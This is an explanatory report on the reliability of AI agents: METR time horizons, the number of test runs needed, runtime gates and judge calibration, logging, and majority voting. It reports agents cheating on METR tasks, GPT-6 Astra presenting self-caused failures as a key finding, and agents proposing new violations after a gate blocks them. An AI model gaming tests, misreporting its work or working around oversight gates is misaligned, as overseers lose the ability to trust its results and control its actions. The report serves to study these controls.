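Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. This matters for companies that send low-confidence results to a reviewer.

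### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability and reliability are independent properties, so waiting for more capable models may not be enough. An agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent, but they say a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within a limited range of tasks. In their tests, smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

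The way consistency is calculated may be a less worrying explanation. A small model that always fails a task gets a full point for consistency on it. A larger model that solves the same task half the time has an expected consistency score of only 0.2 over five runs, even though it is the better choice for that task. Some of the missing progress in consistency could therefore come from tasks that agents never used to complete and now sometimes do.

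The overall score also has limited room to rise. Most models already scored close to the maximum for handling faults and changed environments, which together make up two thirds of the robustness score. Two thirds of the consistency score depends on how the agent works rather than whether it succeeds: a sixth on the mix of actions, a sixth on their order, and a third on resource use. A regular sequence of actions is useful to an auditor but matters little to a customer waiting for a refund.

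These points weaken the headline about 24 months of slow progress more than they weaken the individual findings. An agent that succeeded 100% of the time would also be consistent, but that doesn't help a company until such an agent exists. An agent that always reaches the right final state can still do so without the customer's confirmation, which is why the safety judge read whole conversations.

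Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks, each run with one harness, cover only a small part of what agents do, and that the model judging safety can be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings where they are most accurate. The study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for the newest models.

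### Rewording, faults and vague requests

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", still affected many models, with modest improvements in the latest ones. Their metric divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This may understate the problem, because an agent that fails five tasks it had passed and passes five it had failed has the same accuracy as before and scores 1.

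They find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults yet have trouble with wording. This is probably because a timeout or a failed login comes with an error message, which helps agents recover, as in Gupta's fault tests. An agent gets no warning when it misreads a sentence or when a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, so high scores for fault robustness don't mean that an agent can handle silent faults.

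Repeated runs differ more when the request is vague. Yagubyan included four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". On these, the arguments that agents used in repeated runs overlapped by an average of 0.52 out of 1, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. The six models did not differ reliably on this measure, and Yagubyan concludes that engineers should reduce ambiguity before they switch models.

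That advice is easy to follow, but the evidence for putting it ahead of a better model is weak, because success correlated with the similarity of the tool sequences, not of the arguments. Agents succeeded in 90% of runs where sequence similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61% where it was lower. Sequence similarity also varied by model, averaging 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the other five. Size made little difference among those five, since GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 and the full GPT-4.1 scored 0.91.

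### Task horizons at 50% and 80% success

The clearest evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task an agent can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR normally runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve to the results. With the length on a logarithmic scale, the chance of success at length $t$ is

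$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon, $h_{50}$, is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models, using METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
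|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 18% |

The 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. An agent that can do half of the day-long tasks in the set may be dependable only on tasks of an hour or two, but that limit is rising quickly.

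These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, and METR (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. Cheating also distorts the results. In a review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success, so METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

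### Testing the constant-failure-rate model

The simplest model of these results assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, whatever the task. It is the continuous version of multiplying the success rates of individual steps. With a failure rate of $\lambda$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the horizon for success rate $q$ is $-\ln q/\lambda$. The failure rate cancels out when one divides two horizons:

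$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 32\%, \qquad \frac{h_{99}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx 1.5\%$$

All six models in the table have ratios below 32%. Opus 4.6 should have an 80% horizon of almost four hours under the statistical model, but its measured 80% horizon is 70 minutes. The wide intervals make any single ratio doubtful, and the six models were tested on the same tasks, so their errors may be related. Still, the statistical model seems to overestimate success on short tasks.

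METR's results for individual tasks suggest why. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Difficulty evidently depends on much more than length. The agent fails some short tasks every time, which keeps its average success rate below 80% until tasks become very short.

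As with agent A earlier, a few trials will reveal many of the requests that the agent almost always fails. The pattern also means that an 80% horizon doesn't guarantee 80% success on any particular task, so the company has to test the agent on its own tasks.

METR does not report a 99% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, the early Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be about 15 minutes. Extending METR's own curve gives about 3 minutes, because that curve falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Both figures are extrapolations, but they are far below 17 hours.

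The same numbers imply that, if the trend holds, agents would reach 80% success on a task at Mythos Preview's 50% horizon after about two and a half doublings, or 11 months. They would reach 99% after two to three years, depending on which of the two curves is right. An expensive workaround is therefore hard to justify for a task that agents already do fairly well, unless the company needs the agent now.

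But the longest tasks that agents can attempt are getting longer at the same pace. If companies keep giving agents tasks at that limit, the agents will keep failing often, though on different tasks. The rapid spread of write access in the Notion survey suggests that companies do give agents more to do as the agents improve.

### Tests on real work

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained and software can check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. The research group Epoch AI tests how models handle real work more directly, by giving them tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

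In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led six models with an average score of 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The score is the share of the grading criteria for employees that a model's output met, not the share of tasks it completed. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, an error that would be easy to miss in a finished document. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's style. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

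Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of the six met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even a top benchmark score did not mean that a model's work was good enough.

Some evidence is encouraging for people who expect better models to solve the problem. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Individual tasks can therefore cross the threshold while others stay below it. These tests mainly measure output quality, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would do equally well on a second attempt.

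EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports larger differences between models on a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Choosing a better model would help a lot here, but even the best one failed about three days in ten.

### How many runs a reliability claim needs

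Whether 70% or even 90% is good enough depends on who sees the output first. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable on its own. Suppose a company decides to let its refund agent work alone once it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The reasoning is the same as for testing whether an agent breaks a rule. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs enough independent runs that an agent at exactly 99% would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

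$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

It therefore needs 299 runs without a single failure. If it wants to allow one failure, it needs 473 runs, and it has to decide on the number before it starts:

| Success rate to establish | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

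An agent needs a true success rate well above 99% to have a good chance of passing. At 99.5%, it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and at 99.9% it would do so 74% of the time.

The runs also have to cover different requests. Repeating the water-bottle return 299 times would show only that the agent can handle that return. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, make 130 runs but contain only 26 situations. Even if an agent never failed, 26 independent successes would support a claim of only 89% reliability. Published benchmarks of this size can't establish the reliability that many companies want.

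Mistakes in the test cases become a serious problem at this level. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent would fail about three of 299 cases on average and have only a 5% chance of passing them all. METR cites potentially broken tasks as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring that horizon would also require many more tasks, most of them very short.

A busy company may receive 299 refund requests in a morning, but someone has to determine the correct result for each one before using them to test an agent, and then repeat the test for each new model. New models come quickly. Epoch's October test included Fable 5.1, and its November test used Fable 5.2.

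Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure is very rare. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that through testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure. The regulators also set requirements for how the system works, such as deterministic execution of flight-critical software.

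## Which requirements can an outside check enforce?

When testing can't show that a mistake is rare enough, a company can try to make the mistake impossible. A gate does this for some requirements, such as a spending limit, however badly the agent reasons, but no gate can do it for others. Computer scientists worked out much of what separates the two kinds of requirement long before anyone deployed an LLM agent.

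### Violations with a definite moment

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far but no information about later steps. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules that forbid some event. Every violation of such a rule happens at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later in the run can undo it.

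One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops any attempt to send a message.

Another example is the requirement that a seller deliver what a customer has paid for. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. If the seller does nothing, the customer never gets the goods, but there is never a point at which the violation is final, because the seller could still deliver later.

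Adding a deadline to a rule sets a definite moment at which it is broken, but doesn't make it enforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because the violation happens when time runs out, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. Similarly, a gate can block a refund until the customer has confirmed it, but can't ensure that the money arrives within 14 days.

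### A payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that use tools. The main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for its user:

| Requirement | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Transfers to any one recipient stay below a daily cap | Yes, with a counter |
| The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access | Yes, with a yes/no flag |
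| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No |
| No personal data goes to anyone off the approved list | Only as well as a judge can recognize personal data |

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient each day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent Ana $900 today. The gate would block a further $200 but allow $100. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own dates could start a new total by mistake.

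The gate can't enforce the confirmation rule, for the same reason it can't enforce the seller's delivery. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to allow or block it immediately. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks assistants that would have confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it can't reverse the payment.

A company can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. The new rule could require the confirmation before the payment, or block each new payment until the assistant has confirmed the last one, so that at most one payment is unconfirmed at a time. Orchestration code could also send the confirmation itself, or hold each payment in a queue until its confirmation exists. Ray's result doesn't rule out these designs, because it covers only gates that must decide on each proposal as it arrives.

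### Why the limit holds

Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters anything when the agent's proposals comply. Soundness alone would be easy to achieve, because a gate that blocks everything is sound.

The main theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to every factual question in the rule, and that at least one course of action complies. Then, for a rule $P$,

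$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \text{ is recognizable}$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of histories in which no violation has happened yet. It is recognizable if the gate's states, stored values and counters are enough to tell whether a history belongs to it.

If both conditions hold, the gate is simple to build. It tracks the history and refuses any action that would take the history out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. It therefore stops every violation before it takes effect and never blocks an agent that complies.

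If the rule isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every finite opening part of that run could still have continued into a compliant one. For example, a payment could be followed by other actions forever, with no confirmation. If the agent proposes such a run step by step, a transparent gate must allow each action, because the actions so far could still be the start of a compliant run. The gate therefore allows the entire run, which breaks the rule, so it can't be both sound and transparent. This remains true even if the gate decides partly at random.

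Ray also shows that if a rule language has a test for zero and two counters that can go up and down, no program can work out for every possible rule whether it would ever block anything. Caps, quotas and revocations need only counters that go up. The check is possible for a language limited to such rules, so a company loses little by choosing a simple language.

### Missed violations and false blocks

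The rule about personal data is a safety property, because the violation happens when the email goes out. But no database field records whether an email contains personal data, so a model has to classify the email, and the theorem's assumption of correct answers no longer holds.

A typical judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks any score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but blocks more permitted actions. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are violations, and that the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else:

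| | Violations | Permitted actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

The judge is right about 98% of the actions, yet two thirds of its blocks are wrong, because permitted actions outnumber violations 99 to 1. If $q$ is the share of violations, $\beta$ the miss rate and $\alpha$ the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

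$$\frac{q(1-\beta)}{q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha}$$

If the violation rate were 10%, 84% of the same judge's blocks would be correct. To predict how often its employees will deal with false alarms, a company therefore needs to know how often its own agent breaks the rule, as well as the vendor's error rates.

The information a check has about an action sets the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, and Ray points out that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better. More information can help if the judge is able to use it. Ray made 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from another tool's output, and only the user's instructions counted as authorization. A judge that sees only the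 call can't distinguish the two cases. With the context included, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave both calls equal scores in the rest.

Adding judges can also block more permitted actions. If the gate blocks an action whenever any judge rejects it, five judges that each wrongly block 2% of permitted actions will together block between 2% and 10% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap.

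A company can also avoid the judge by choosing a stricter rule that code can check exactly. For example, it could forbid all email to anyone not on the approved list, whatever the email contains. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one but may also forbid harmless behaviour. The email rule would therefore suit an assistant that writes mostly to colleagues better than one that answers new customers, for which it would be a bad choice.

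### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

Developers often pick a threshold because the results look reasonable. Conformal calibration instead derives one from a stated limit on misses:

1. People label $n$ past actions as violations, and the judge scores each of them.
2. The company chooses the highest miss rate it will accept, $\delta$.
3. Software calculates $k = \lfloor (n+1)\delta \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores.
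4. The gate blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. If $k$ is zero, it blocks everything.

The method assumes that the examples and future violations are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of situations and their order carries no information. The next violation's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The violation gets through only if its score takes one of the lowest $k$ places, and the chance of that is at most $k/(n+1) \le \delta$. With 199 examples and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 10 and the chance is at most 10 in 200.

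The resulting certificate guarantees that the gate will miss at most 5% of violations on average. This holds even for a very bad judge, because the judge's errors lead to more false blocks rather than more missed violations. With fewer than 19 examples, the gate can meet a 5% limit only by blocking everything.

Ray's tests show that this can block many ordinary requests. Twenty-three judges scored 97 ordinary requests and 35 harmful ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Ray calibrated each judge on half of the harmful requests at a time, which gave it only 17 or 18 examples. That is too few for a 5% limit on missed harmful requests, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10% limit, a gate using Google's Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the harmful requests but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter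 Qwen judge missed 6.4% and wrongly blocked only 3% at the same limit. The AgentDojo requests had no surrounding conversation, which probably made them harder to judge.

Long tasks need a stricter limit on each action. To keep the chance of any violation over 20 actions below 5%, Ray divides the 5% by 20, which gives a limit of 0.25% per action. The gate then needs at least 399 labelled violations before it can let any action through. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids the division, provided that future tasks resemble the recorded ones.

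Some judges return only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead proposes searching for a system prompt for the judge that lets through as much harmless work as possible while keeping the certified miss rate below the limit.

### What the certificate doesn't cover

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of examples a company might have collected, so the rate for the one set it has may be higher. With 199 examples, about one set in ten would produce a threshold that misses more than 7% of violations. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) raises this problem for a related method, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). *Conformal Policy Control* defends the average as the natural guarantee for deciding whether something is safe to deploy across a population. That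 reasoning fits a vendor with thousands of customers better than a hospital with one agent.

A low average error rate can also include frequent errors in the fields where they do the most harm. In a payment call, for example, a wrong payee does far more harm than a clumsy message. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a type of field makes up a share $p$ of all fields, an overall error limit of $\alpha$ allows an error rate of up to $\alpha/p$ within that type. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of fields in the paper's data, so a 1% overall limit could permit errors in about 8% of them. The paper studied fields altered by untrusted text, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes.

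To address this, they set a separate threshold for each type of field. This requires enough examples of every type, including the rare ones, which often matter most. For credentials, they had at most 22 examples to calibrate on, but a 1% limit requires 99. They therefore pool the rarest types, which brings back some of the averaging across types.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, since products, customers and models all change. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), thresholds set on one dataset exceeded the error limit on 14 of 16 transfers to another. A version that kept adjusting its threshold also failed on 14. A monitor that received the correct result for every item, including those it had held back, stayed within the limit on all 16. The paper proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the items it lets through, no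 procedure that ever lets anything through can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change. A company that wants to keep its certificate valid must therefore examine blocked actions as well.

### Blocking changes later proposals

Companies usually test a judge on recordings of the agent working without a gate. These recordings don't include the other actions an agent tries after a gate blocks it.

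Ray illustrates this with two imaginary systems that behave identically without a gate and get the same scores from the judge. After a gate blocks them, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. The second system needs a much stricter gate, but no analysis of the original recordings could tell the two apart.

The same paper illustrates the problem with a small numerical model. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of high-scoring proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. If the gate allows the first proposal, the task ends. Otherwise, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score.

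A gate that blocks only high scores lets violations through in 36% of tasks, but the estimate from recordings is only $0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$ because it leaves out second attempts. After the gate blocks a high-scoring proposal, the second attempt is a violation 60% of the time, and the gate lets it through because its score is low. This adds $0.4 \times 0.6 = 24\%$.

A gate can wrongly block far fewer proposals if it remembers the earlier score. To keep violations to 5% of tasks, a gate with a fixed threshold wrongly blocks 1.14 proposals per task on average, while the best gate that also uses the earlier score wrongly blocks 0.55. Ray chose these numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often real agents retry in this way.

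Experiments with real agents confirm that blocking a call has effects of its own. *Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Bandara and colleagues) tests a gate called JevAct, which combines code that checks database records with a small model that answers yes/no questions about the conversation. When JevAct flags a call, the agent gets feedback and can revise it. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, JevAct raised GPT-4.1's pass^3 from 26% to 40%, while sending back every database change once, without checking it, raised it only to 28%. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both methods raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, so for that agent the benefit may have come entirely from having to reconsider.

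Some newer methods try to build these reactions into the calibration. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers thresholds whose use changes the data they apply to. *Conformal Policy Control* corrects for changes in the agent's behaviour, using the exact probabilities of each action under the old and new versions. It still depends on incoming requests staying similar, and customers of a commercial model may not have access to those probabilities. Ray more practically advises running the same tasks with and without the gate, and reporting task success and the share of blocked calls alongside the violations.

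### What the log has to record

A gate can apply a rule about past events only if the relevant events were recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, October 2026) tested how often they are. The study checked recorded agent runs from public benchmarks with MonPoly, a program that evaluates rules about the order, timing and content of events. Each of its five general rules required an approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money.

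None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contained an approval, and none had timestamps. The exception "unless someone approved it earlier" could therefore never apply, so the rules, though written in formal logic, flagged every action of the risky types, just as a list of forbidden words would have. They flagged 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of harmless banking runs, where the task often requires moving money.

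Also recording the payee's identity let a rule flag only transfers to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier transaction records. In banking, this cut the share of harmless runs flagged by the transfer rule from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered the share of harmful transfers caught from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs for this model, but the narrower rule also reduced false alarms across 700 such runs pooled from many models, removing 75 and adding none.

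Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event:

- the time, the actor and the session
- the tool, the action and the object it affects
- the recipient and the source of the information
- an approval number
- the state before and after
- how far the company trusts the source

The harness already has all of this when it runs a tool call, so recording it takes little extra work. The timestamp alone makes time-based rules possible. For example, if a customer's consent lasts 24 hours, the same data export is allowed 12 hours after the consent but forbidden 48 hours after it.

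Extra fields don't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user states a task once and the agent works alone. In τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation and the customer keeps talking, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an approval before a change to the database. The exact share is uncertain because Kekatos and colleagues found these approvals by searching for typical phrases. They also only replayed recordings, so their false-alarm rates don't measure how many tasks a live gate would have spoiled.

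Even with a complete log, a rule has to cover every route to an action. Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send one. An agent that can email a customer may also be able to share a document or comment on a ticket, and a rule attached only to the email tool would miss both.

### Forbidding bad actions and getting good results

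The enforceable rules in Ray's table are safety properties, which limit what an agent may do. An agent that does nothing breaks none of them, but it also never returns a customer's water bottle, and customers mostly care about what the agent gets done.

The JevAct paper measures part of this gap. Of 260 labelled calls that would have changed a database, 101 were incorrect. A gate that correctly answered every question JevAct had derived from the company's policy would still have let through 42 of those, about two in five, because the questions covered the policy and not what the customer had asked for. Returning the office chair instead of the bottle is this kind of mistake.

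Omissions are harder still to prevent, because there is no bad action to block. Developers can sometimes check the requirement when the agent tries to give up. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, JevAct checks that the agent has tried the necessary troubleshooting steps before it transfers the customer or says that nothing more can be done. The rule against giving up before trying these steps is a safety property, so a check can enforce it, even though no check can enforce that the agent fixes the customer's phone.

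With JevAct, all eight agents tested on these tasks became more consistent, and their pass^3 rose by 17 points on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check for giving up, and the improvement disappeared in a test with a different simulated customer. The developers switched this check off for the airline because, in advance tests, it flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly. An airline agent often has good reason to stop, since many requests break the policy.

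JevAct also isn't sound in Ray's sense. Once an agent has used its one or two revisions, its next proposal goes through unchecked. This keeps a faulty check from trapping the agent, but it also means the agent can still break any rule.

### Requirements nobody can write down fully

Some requirements are hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly what would violate them. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for recognizing them. A requirement suits a gate if the facts are available before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, and correcting the action afterwards would be too late.

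Koch applies the rubric to an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" score high, while "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low. Koch would handle fairness through the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions. The rubric is a proposal based on earlier literature, and Koch hasn't tested whether companies that follow it place their controls better.

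A company could still try to turn fairness into a rule, for example by requiring at least three quotes for every purchase. Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but an agent can comply while always ranking the same supplier first. Koch warns about this kind of substitution, in which a precise rule replaces a broader aim and people then treat compliance as success.

Formal proof doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to write a complete specification, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out. To find gaps, Schneider advises deriving consequences from the formal rule, trying it on particular scenarios, and comparing the results with what people meant. This finds many errors, but only in situations that somebody thinks to try.

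### Why partial enforcement still helps

People who favour gates can accept all of these limits, because a gate doesn't have to guarantee a good result to be useful. Completely removing even one type of failure helps, and neither testing nor a better prompt can do that.

JevAct's component tests offer some support. With no gate, GPT-4.1 completed 50% of the airline tasks. Code that checked only facts in the tool records raised this to 68%, and adding the model's questions about the conversation raised it to 72%. Most of the gain came from the code check, which involves no judgement. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 72% could easily be chance.

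Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so a company can add a gate after an incident without weakening the existing ones. For deployment, Ray recommends putting everything that code can check into exact rules and calibrating a judge only for what remains.

The protection an exact rule provides depends on what it covers. Ray's daily cap applies to each recipient separately, so an agent that mistakenly paid $1,000 to each of 500 people would not exceed it. A second cap, on the day's total, would limit the company's loss to a known amount even if every decision the agent made that day was wrong.

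## Can repeated runs and second opinions correct an unreliable agent?

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts. Computer memory flips bits and communication lines lose them, but extra bits let the hardware detect and repair the errors, so software can treat the memory and the lines as exact. A company could try the same with a refund agent that handles four out of five requests correctly, either by running the agent several times and taking the most common answer or by having a second model check its work. Neither method needs access to the model's weights.

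Repeated runs have to stop before they change anything, since three complete runs could issue three refunds. The harness can collect three proposed tool calls, compare them and run only the one it selects.

### Three runs and a vote

If each run is right with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers three right answers, and the second covers exactly two.

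| Success rate of one run | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, same errors every time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 65% | 60% |
| 40% | 35% | 40% |

Voting makes the 40% agent worse because most of its runs are wrong. The formula assumes all the wrong runs give the same answer. If they give different answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

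Whether a vote helps depends on the agent's success rate on each request, not its average over all of them. Agent A from the beginning, which always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, gains nothing from a vote. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so a vote could have changed the outcome only on those.

On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a vote among five answers scored 56.7%, while a single model scored 70.0%. *DIANOIA* (2026) attributes the drop to problems that the model solves less than half the time. The difference is only four of the competition's 30 problems, so its size is uncertain, but the arithmetic above predicts a drop. Voting also needs answers that software can compare. It added just 2 points on a set of short programming tasks, where two correct programs may look different.

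### Errors that the runs share

Repeated runs have the same model, the same prompt and the same ambiguous sentence in the refund policy. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem on how much this limits a vote. Let $S$ stand for everything the runs share, and $p(S)$ for the chance that a run is right given $S$. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches

$$P\left[\,p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right]$$

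Suppose 10% of requests are misleading, and the agent misreads each of these 70% of the time but gets each of the others right 90% of the time. A single run is then right 84% of the time. A vote among thousands of runs would get nearly every ordinary request right and nearly every misleading one wrong, for an overall accuracy of about 90%.

The paper also calculates how many independent voters a group of $n$ is worth if the correlation between any two voters' errors is $\gamma$:

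$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

A thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters, and at a correlation of 0.4, no number of voters is equivalent to more than two and a half independent ones.

Measured correlations are often high. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a related measure and finds values from about 0.24 to 0.85 between open-weight models from different families. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, even an unlimited committee would be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time at those correlations. Voting could therefore reduce errors a lot or hardly at all, and a company has to measure the correlation on its own requests to find out which.

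### Votes among different models

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

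*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model scored 90.5%. Voting did worse partly because the models shared errors: those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It probably also did worse because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes.

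At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" answers that no vote can recover. This may overstate the group's knowledge, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

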